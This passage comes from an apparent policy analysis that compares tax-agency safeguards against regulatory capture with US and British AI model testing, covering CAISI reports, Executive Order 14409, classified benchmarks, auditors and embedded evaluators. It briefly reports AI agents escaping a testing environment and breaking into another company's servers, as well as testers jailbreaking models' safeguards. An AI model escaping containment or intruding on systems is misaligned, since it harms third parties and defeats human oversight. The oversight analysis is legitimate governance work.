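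The accounts of these flaws are believable, because the flaws were embarrassing and both governments endorsed the posts. However, the companies chose which flaws to describe, and they had much less reason to mention a serious one that they had failed to fix.

### Reports on partners and on Chinese developers

If CAISI were protecting its partners, it would likely publish unfavorable findings about other developers and withhold those about its partners. The table lists its public evaluations of specific developers' models up to May 2026, including those from before it was renamed.

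| Developer | Testing partner? | Models and date of report | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), November 2024 | Similar to comparable models in most areas; testers got past the safeguards in most cases |
| OpenAI | Yes | o1, December 2024 | Similar to comparable models, but better at cryptography challenges; no results on safeguards |
| DeepSeek | No | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
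| Moonshot AI | No | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American models; heavily censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek | No | V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind American models, but cheap for its ability |

This table may be incomplete, because NIST's list of CAISI news omits the report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Still, the first two reports covered partners' models, while the three that followed the new mission covered models from Chinese developers. If the 40 evaluations were all of partners' models, CAISI and its predecessor published separate reports on fewer than 5% of them. That summer, NIST published an assessment of another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

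The reports also differ in tone. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". All four American models in the comparison came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies benefit financially from a government warning against a cheap competitor, whether or not they asked for it.

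However, the difference in safeguards is too large to dismiss as political presentation. Later reports also include results that an agency trying to promote American companies would have preferred to omit. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the Chinese model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that V4 Pro cost less than the only comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

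The estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind comes from a statistical method first used to mark exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro's overall performance was similar to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

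The result depends on the choice of tasks. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in science or mathematics, and was behind in hacking, programming and abstract reasoning. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look worst. This is a good safeguard, although someone still had to choose the original set.

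CAISI also left censorship results out of its V4 Pro report, which an agency interested only in embarrassing Chinese developers would be unlikely to do. It had measured censorship in the earlier Chinese models, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish such results where appropriate, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to complain that they were missing (Khanna, 2026).

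### Innocent explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that CAISI followed the Action Plan, which directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to help American developers with security. Chinese open-weight models are also easier to write about, because CAISI can download them without permission and loses no access if the developer dislikes the report. An unreleased American model is a trade secret, and publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it would help attackers.

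These reasons are much weaker once a model is public and its developer has fixed the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic described the flaws in their own systems in general terms, so CAISI could have published an equally safe account in its own words. Britain's institute depends on the same companies for access, but it still published results on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

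CAISI also published some information about its partners' models. Its reports on Chinese models include scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and other American models for comparison. Readers could learn from these scores how capable the American models were, but after 2024 they could not find a separate government report on a partner's weaknesses.

After 2024, CAISI published no separate reports on its partners' models, favourable or unfavourable. That looks more like discretion than promotion, which would have meant publishing only the favourable ones, though CAISI's comparisons with DeepSeek did make its partners look good. None of this shows that a company influenced what CAISI published. The White House decided that CAISI should concentrate on China, and in June 2026 it reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing test findings. In response, a Republican senator asked officials to let CAISI publish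 again (Budd, 2026).

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, became director of CAISI, which tests the AI industry's models. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic.

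The Commerce Department gave a milder version, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying it had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Neither version includes any criticism of how Burns had done the job, which he had held for only four days.

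Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. MeriTalk reports that the company had told the Pentagon its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the two sides were fighting in court. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview.

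There was a reasonable case for caution about Burns, because he would have been in charge of testing models made by people he had worked with until very recently. The usual remedy is to bar such an official from decisions about a former employer, or to require a waiting period for everyone who comes from a developer. None of the reports mentions a general rule of this kind, or any objection to his time at OpenAI, even though OpenAI was also one of CAISI's partners. The administration seems to have been worried about one company in particular rather than about the movement of staff between developers and government.

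Makkai and Braithwaite's findings about former senior managers apply only loosely to Burns, because he had been on Anthropic's technical staff. Nobody can say how he would have treated the company. When he was removed, CAISI lost a director with inside knowledge of how two of the leading developers worked, and his removal probably made other researchers at out-of-favour companies less likely to apply.

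Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He was director when CAISI announced the agreements of May 2026. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months. An official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of CAISI. In his letter, Khanna refers to reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns, and asks the department to explain their departures.

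A body with this much turnover is poorly equipped to resist pressure from anyone. A new director needs time to learn which test results are reliable and which company objections are excuses, and an acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time to learn this.

Political control of this kind differs from regulatory capture because officials may serve the government's interests against those of a company. There is no sign that it affected CAISI's results. The agreement with Anthropic continued, and the V4 Pro report, which came out about a week after Burns left, treats Anthropic's model no worse than OpenAI's. But testers who saw a director lose his job over his former employer might hesitate to publish findings that helped a company the White House disliked or hurt one it favoured. A developer could then get gentle treatment by winning over the officials who appoint the director,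 without having to win over the testers.

Some members of Congress want to give CAISI a firmer legal basis. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, has called for a law making it a permanent part of NIST. Such a law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but the White House could still replace the director unless the law also limited the grounds for dismissal.

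## The classified US testing framework since June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second US testing arrangement alongside CAISI's agreements with developers. Like those agreements, it is voluntary, but its central test is classified. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models the arrangement covers. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only an advisory role.

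### How the order works

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to work out the details. It provides for four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests. The NSA's director decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting White House advisers and the agency that protects civilian networks.
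3. If it passes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its first partners on 1 March. The government could have it from 30 January. But 30 days is a maximum, so handing the model over on 22 February would also be within the order's terms. The order doesn't specify how long the NSA may take to make its decision in the second step, or whether that time counts towards the 30 days.

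An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. By the British institute's estimates, 30 days would be enough for its first two tiers of testing, and 90 would probably be enough for all three. But the American benchmark measures only hacking, so it may need less time.

That narrow scope is a weakness, because a model could be very good at helping people make biological weapons and still fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

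The order also does not specify what happens after a bad result. Officials may share their assessment with the developer, but the order gives them no new power to demand changes or delay a release, and it does not provide for telling the public.

The order's section on testing ends with a clause that prevents only that section from being read as authorising a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. The clause does not rule out mandatory licensing under other laws, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under those laws. The government used one of those powers against Anthropic about two weeks after Trump signed the order.

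### Who gets a model first

Being a trusted partner is valuable because a model that is good at hacking can find weak points in a bank's or hospital's systems, and early access lets the organisation repair them before attackers have anything similar. Elsewhere, the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that should get this kind of help.

The framework contains no rule for choosing among partners. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu objects that without public criteria nobody can assess whether a partner deserves its place. If one regional bank gets a covered model a month before its competitor, the competitor has no published standard to appeal to. Szudoczky and Majdanska advise tax agencies to publish clear conditions and apply them to everyone who meets them,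 and the same advice holds here.

Keeping the list short is reasonable because each additional partner is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. That risk justifies a strict standard for adding partners, but the standard can still be public.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the White House was divided over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see. The Journal's headline linked the change to growing concerns about national security.

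The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) protested in a letter on 26 June to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He accepted much of the security case, writing that adversaries might steal American technology or attack it by planting malicious instructions or corrupt data, and that the NSA had the expertise to help. But he wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and evaluators.

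His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which he thought had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not complain that the public was learning too little about the weaknesses of American models. The White House could therefore have granted most of what he wanted without publishing anything about Anthropic or OpenAI.

CAISI published again three weeks later, on a Chinese model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. NIST's summary (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 might resist some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can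 get around its safeguards.

This assessment weakens the security argument for a complete halt. CAISI published how well a model can hack even though anyone could download the model and use it to hack. Publishing a similar comparison for an American model already on sale would hardly be more dangerous, since its developer can monitor and block users. The argument is much stronger for models that are still secret and for flaws that a developer hasn't fixed.

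CAISI has since published more, including the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with the British institute, but most of its work since the summer concerns methods. In October it issued NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, NIST requests comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

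ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, therefore goes a little too far in reporting that the centre has stopped publishing its research. However, the public still has no recent report from the centre on any particular American model.

### A finished framework that stayed secret

The White House announced on 3 August, two days after the deadline, that it had completed the testing framework. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. An official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

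The White House would not say who had seen the document (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*) and did not disclose when companies would start to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day. It may also have invited smaller developers, but any it left out were at a disadvantage because they could not read the rules anywhere else.

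Later in August the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in the programme but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Liu could find no public definition of a covered frontier model. There was no sign of a published text by early December, so outsiders still can't tell how many models, if any, the government has tested under the order.

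By October CAISI had been renamed CAISSI. The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. NIST describes CAISSI's official remit as leading *unclassified* evaluations, which leaves the classified benchmark to others. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

In November the centre still had no permanent head, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in. The White House has become more involved in its daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from The Information that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to manage the centre with him about six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days. The administration now planned to move three senior staff to the White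 House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people welcome this because a testing body close to the president may get more attention and money. Critics told the news agency that officials might politicise the centre's decisions, or might mute its findings to please the technology industry. The evidence for these two dangers differs.

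### What "voluntary" means

In mid-June the government restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5 altogether, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the Congressional Research Service's account, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government acted through a letter imposing export controls, which normally limit the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad.

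Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. That fear was reasonable, given what Mythos 5 did a month later when the British institute tested it with some safeguards switched off. The restrictions were also temporary.

They still change what it means for a company to join the framework voluntarily. In July there were reports that officials were choosing who could use new models. Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request to delay British testing followed in September. A developer has no legal duty to submit a model to the NSA, but it may well hesitate to refuse officials who can take its products off the market and may also influence which customers it can serve.

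Ayres and Braithwaite would accept a strong power behind a cooperative programme, but in their pyramid regulators impose the harsher penalties when a company refuses to comply. Anthropic had shared models with government testers since 2024, and there is no public sign that the restrictions were a punishment for refusing.

This matters because a threat can discourage cooperation as well as encourage it. Let L be what a restriction would cost a developer, p the chance of one if it submits a model for testing, and q the chance if it does not. Submitting the model reduces its expected loss by

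(q − p) × L.

Suppose a restriction would cost a developer $500 million (L). If officials are more suspicious of developers that stay away, the chance of a restriction might be 6% without submitting the model (q) and 2% with submitting it (p), so submitting has an expected value of $20 million. If officials mainly restrict models whose abilities they have seen, the two percentages might be reversed, and submitting would have an expected cost of $20 million. A harsher penalty increases L, which strengthens whichever incentive already exists. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order.

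The administration could improve the incentive by publishing what triggers a restriction and promising developers time to fix any flaw they disclose. Instead, its public statements have been inconsistent. At the end of September, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". By November his administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were policing themselves, so the accord resembles a tax control framework that no tax agency has examined.

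Two weeks later, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force began work with a 120-day timetable and a harsher tone, telling AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." It would be hard for a company to tell which of these arrangements it could safely ignore.

### The case for classification

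Some of this secrecy is necessary. A realistic test of a model's hacking ability may include unpatched weaknesses in real software, and publishing the test would expose them to attackers and reveal something about what the NSA knows.

Secrecy also keeps the test accurate. If the questions circulate online, they will soon end up in developers' training data, and a model can then score well because it has seen the answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Publishing the threshold creates a similar problem, because a developer could adjust a model to score just below it.

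Developers are more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep it secret. The order promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of the best models in federal systems makes those systems a target.

These are good reasons to classify the questions, the threshold and any flaw that hasn't been fixed, but they don't require everything else to be secret. For example, Scale developed a test with CAISSI made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both good and harmful purposes. Scale withheld the questions but still reported results from about 30 models. The best model got roughly 67% right, and models mostly answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale sells testing services to governments, so it has an interest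 in saying that they need private tests, but its report shows that a tester can publish useful findings without releasing the questions.

The government could likewise disclose which developers take part, how many models it has tested, how long it had each one, and what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner. An attacker would learn very little from any of this.

### Capture, favouritism and political control

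Secrecy hides capture by the companies better than it hides the programme's other dangers. The industry as a whole would benefit if the NSA set its threshold so high that few models exceeded it, or played down bad results. Nobody outside would see the scores or the threshold, and neither the officials nor the companies would have much reason to complain.

Liu sees a related weakness in the order, which she reads as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outsider who could catch a mistake. The wording is slightly ambiguous, but this is the natural reading. HMRC had a similar problem when its commissioners approved settlements they had negotiated themselves. The order does not have the NSA's director bargain with companies over the result, but an honest mistake could still last for years.

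The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which has another reason to be lenient. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with companies to give agency staff wide access to the most advanced models. The government is therefore a customer for the models it tests. Officials who are waiting to use a model may be slow to conclude that its developer should hold it back, even if the developer never lobbies them.

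There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, and the restrictions on Anthropic are evidence against wholesale capture. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that wanted no scrutiny would be unlikely to do that, although it might prefer a small civilian tester to a spy agency.

Favouritism is different because it harms some companies for the benefit of others. Suppose three rival models score 71, 74 and 78 on the classified benchmark, and the NSA sets the threshold at 75. Only the third developer then faces the extra scrutiny. The NSA may have a good technical reason for choosing 75, or an official may dislike the third developer. An outsider would see the same result either way.

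Anthropic's case raises this difficulty. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took concerns about Anthropic's safety to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, whose department is listed first in the order's section on testing. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but also builds its own models. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had publicly expressed his dislike of Anthropic. Amazon's concerns may have been well founded, and they may have had nothing to do with the restrictions. Finding out whether officials singled Anthropic out would require comparing its models' test results with those of models they did not restrict.

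Favouritism is harder to hide through secrecy than capture is, because a company that is treated worse than its rivals has a motive to speak up. Anthropic could compare its own treatment with what it knows of its rivals' treatment. But it doesn't know their scores, and complaining about officials who control access to its market could hurt its business.

Politicians can control the tester without benefiting any company. Some of that control is legitimate, because elected leaders are entitled to decide what a public agency works on. Trump's choice to concentrate on hacking may be too narrow, but it is an ordinary policy decision. Political control becomes a problem when politicians influence a finding, or the treatment of a particular company, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. HMRC accepted a similar limit when it admitted that Dave Hartnett should not have considered possible embarrassment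 to the Chancellor when deciding what to do about Goldman Sachs.

The halt to publication, Burns's removal and the new reporting lines all became known within weeks or months, mostly because officials talked to journalists. Reorganising an agency upsets people, and some of them leave and give interviews. The officials have described control over the centre's staff and over what it may publish, but nothing they have said shows that the White House has changed a test result. An instruction to do so would be harder to discover, because it could be given in a single conversation about a classified report, and an official who revealed it might be committing a crime. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect colleagues still at the centre, even though they were discussing only whom those colleagues reported to.

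## Which tax safeguards could carry over to model testing

The tax agencies all had strong legal powers before they offered companies a cooperative arrangement, whereas the AI institutes started with cooperation and still have few legal powers. This difference explains much of the table below, which compares the seven cases on the safeguards that mattered most in tax.

| Case | Power to compel | Separation of roles | Outside reader of individual files | Publication | Equal terms | Sanctions used | Measurable outcome |
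|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC, Britain | Yes | Yes, since 2012 for the largest settlements | National Audit Office | Totals and test samples | Common settlement rules; Goldman Sachs a disputed exception | Penalties and court cases, never special measures | Estimated unpaid tax |
| Dutch and Austrian schemes | Yes | Weak in the Netherlands | None for the tax positions that officials accepted | Surveys and one audit study | Dutch scheme open to all large organisations; Austrian pilot excluded banks | Corrections after audits | Audit corrections, with no clear benefit |
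| CAP, United States | Only after the company files | Same agency reviews a sample | Auditors mainly studied the programme as a whole | Some programme figures | Open to eligible volunteers | No expulsions found in 2013 | Audit time and extra tax, but not compliance |
| ATO, Australia | Yes | A second senior official signs | Retired judges and the national auditor | Number, value and average reduction of settlements | Similar reductions for large and small taxpayers | A$406 million in penalties on five companies in 2025–26 | Estimated share of tax paid |
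| AISI, Britain | No | Unpublished | None known | Some critical results on partners | Terms unpublished | None available | Flaws that developers fixed |
| CAISI agreements, United States | No | Unpublished | None known | Separate reports only on Chinese models since 2024 | Terms unpublished | None available | Flaws that developers fixed |
| Executive Order 14409, United States | Not in the order | NSA sets and applies the threshold | None known | None | No public criteria for trusted partners | Export controls on Anthropic, under other powers | None public |

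The outcomes in the tax rows are weak evidence because no programme has convincingly shown that cooperation itself made companies more compliant. The safeguards with the best record only make bad deals harder to approve or easier to find.

### What an institute could adopt without a new law

An AI institute could adopt HMRC's separation of roles by putting one team in charge of negotiating access to models and having another approve the findings. The officials who negotiate access have the most to lose from a harsh report, because they have to ask the same developer for its next model.

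This separation depends on having enough experts, which HMRC once lacked at the top. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and should be able to manage it. CAISI would find it harder because it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head.

Keeping good records would be even easier. Australian tax officials now document settlement talks as they happen. An institute could likewise keep every draft it shows to a developer and record the reason for each change. A later reviewer could then tell whether the developer had corrected a mistake or talked the testers out of a finding.

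The ATO publishes how many settlements it makes and how far it reduced its claims. A testing institute could likewise publish how many days it had each model before release, whether it received a version without safeguards, and how many of its requests developers refused. There are so few developers that readers might guess which one had refused. Tax secrecy would rule out that kind of disclosure, but in model testing the main obstacle is probably the wording of the voluntary agreements, which the institutes could ask to change.

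Findings about AI models also go out of date much faster than findings about tax, so a four-year cycle like the ATO's would be too slow. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that each finding list the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change. For example, a test might find that a model is safe to use without internet access. If the developer then connects it to the internet, the finding expires and the developer should stop citing it.

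### What needs a legal power

The ATO demanded documents when it uncovered the PwC leak, but no AI institute in the table has the power to do so. The new British clause would change that if Parliament passes it and inspectors can ask for internal records as well as the model.

Tax agencies also have the advantage that every company has to file a return, which officials can compare with what the company told them earlier. An AI institute has no routine filing to compare with what a developer chooses to tell it.

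ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an American advocacy group's plan for federal regulation, would require developers to report confidentially to the government every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research. They would also have to report major changes within four business days. As with tax returns, the companies would supply the figures themselves, but a false figure would be on record, and an examiner could later check it against the company's logs.

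### Reviewing a test when nobody has defined the right answer

Sir Andrew Park could judge HMRC's settlements because tax disputes have a right answer in principle, and a court will decide it if the parties can't agree. No court has ruled on how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give, or how often a safeguard may fail. A retired judge with full access to a testing institute's files would have no similar benchmark for judging its decisions.

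A reviewer could still check that the institute's public statements match its private ones. If a confidential report recorded that testers got past a model's safeguards in 46 of 50 attempts, and the public summary mentioned "some remaining weaknesses", a reviewer could see the problem without a theory of AI safety. The reviewer could also check whether the testers had dropped a planned test, and whether their conclusions follow from their results. In Britain, the National Audit Office could probably do this if it hired technical experts, much as it hired Park.

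This would detect softened findings but not low standards. If an institute honestly reports that a model passed a very easy test, its public and private accounts will agree. ARI tries to deal with this by separating the question of whether a developer follows its own safety framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always decide whether the frameworks are good enough, using minimum standards it sets itself.

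Such standards would partly substitute for a tax code, but regulators would write them with advice from the companies, because the companies have the deepest expertise. Australia's experience with PwC is a reason for regulators to be careful about whom they consult and what those people do with drafts.

### A handful of developers instead of 2,000 companies

HMRC deals with about 2,000 large business groups, so a company that stops cooperating makes up only 0.05% of its programme, and HMRC can still audit it. CAISI has announced agreements with five developers. If one left, CAISI would lose a fifth of its partners and perhaps access to the most capable model in the world.

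Small numbers also make it hard to detect a pattern. If an agency is lenient in one case in ten, a random sample of 30 cases has about a 96% chance of including at least one lenient decision (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). An equally lenient institute that tests five models in a year has only about a 41% chance of making even one such decision, and a single lenient decision could be an accident. A reviewer can read every file but might need several years to tell bias from chance. Comparisons between participants and non-participants were already difficult in the Netherlands and would be hopeless with so few cases.

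A government can watch each company closely when there are only a few. ARI proposes a standing oversight team like the one the US Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks. It would cover only developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI admits that computing power is an imperfect guide to ability, and wants regulators to adopt a definition based on what models can do.

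Rotating the examiners would protect against cultural capture less well than it does in a larger industry, because each examiner would soon have worked with most of the companies.

### Mistakes that nobody can repay

When a tax agency misses an error, it can often collect the money later with interest. Let H be the harm from a mistake and r the share that the agency can expect to recover. The expected lasting loss is

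(1 − r) × H.

If a company underpays its tax by £100 million and the agency can expect to recover 80% of it, the expected loss is £20 million. When a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, so the recoverable share is close to zero and the public bears almost all of the harm.

CAP's partial acceptance letter, which leaves unfinished issues open, is safe because tax mistakes can usually be corrected later. The nearest equivalent in AI is to release a model to a few customers while testing continues. This helps if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it, but withdrawing the model can't undo an attack someone has already carried out with it.

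Testing just before release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before selling it, and that the danger can depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. A test of the finished product would have missed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into another company's servers. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the incident illustrates its point well.

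A government that wants to prevent irreversible harm needs a power it can use quickly, but officials could use that power against companies they dislike. Under ARI's plan, named senior officials could halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic would have been in a much better position under such a rule than it was in June 2026, when the government imposed export controls on it using unpublished criteria.

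### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists suggests reducing the NSA's control over the classified tests by having the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess models. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon.

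The government would pay the assessors, so they wouldn't depend on developers for money. Developers would still grant access voluntarily under the executive order. The order doesn't provide for publishing results, so an honest assessor might have no way to tell the public that officials had overruled it.

The centres would also depend on the Pentagon, which wants to use the models and whose head has publicly attacked Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists is right that the centres would have no financial stake in whether a particular model passes the threshold, but they would have a strong interest in keeping their sponsor happy. The plan would therefore protect findings from company pressure better than from political pressure. An assessor outside the NSA could still catch technical mistakes, and it would be even more useful if Congress's auditors could read its reports.

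### Private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels.

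Companies usually pay their own auditors. The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives, along with standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Auditors would still need the company's permission for access unless a law required the company to grant it. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

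Sending the full report to a regulator is perhaps the paper's most useful idea, because the regulator could check what the company had removed from the public version. But PwC also belonged to a regulated profession and had signed confidentiality agreements. A firm that audits one AI developer and advises another would face a similar temptation. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have a professional interest in the market it describes.

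According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. California has created an official status for verifiers but doesn't require any developer to hire one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

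A company that must be audited can still shop for a lenient auditor. In the final phase of ARI's plan, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If the chosen verifier regularly reported fewer problems than the assigned one, regulators would have evidence of leniency that neither the Dutch nor the American tax studies could produce. The comparison would be fair only if both verifiers had the same access.

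### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei compared the arrangement to having government supervisors work inside banks, as they sometimes do. But the developers' arrangement is voluntary, so unlike banks, they can end it.

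Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов adds that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

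METR seeks donations to fund its work, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it asked for about $5 million for each of its main projects in 2026. AI companies have also given METR access and tokens, the units in which they sell model use. This arrangement is better than relying on fees from the company being evaluated, but METR still can't do the work without access that only the company can give.

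The first results show how important the right to redact is. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. But they had read only an internal risk report and had much less access than the embedded team.

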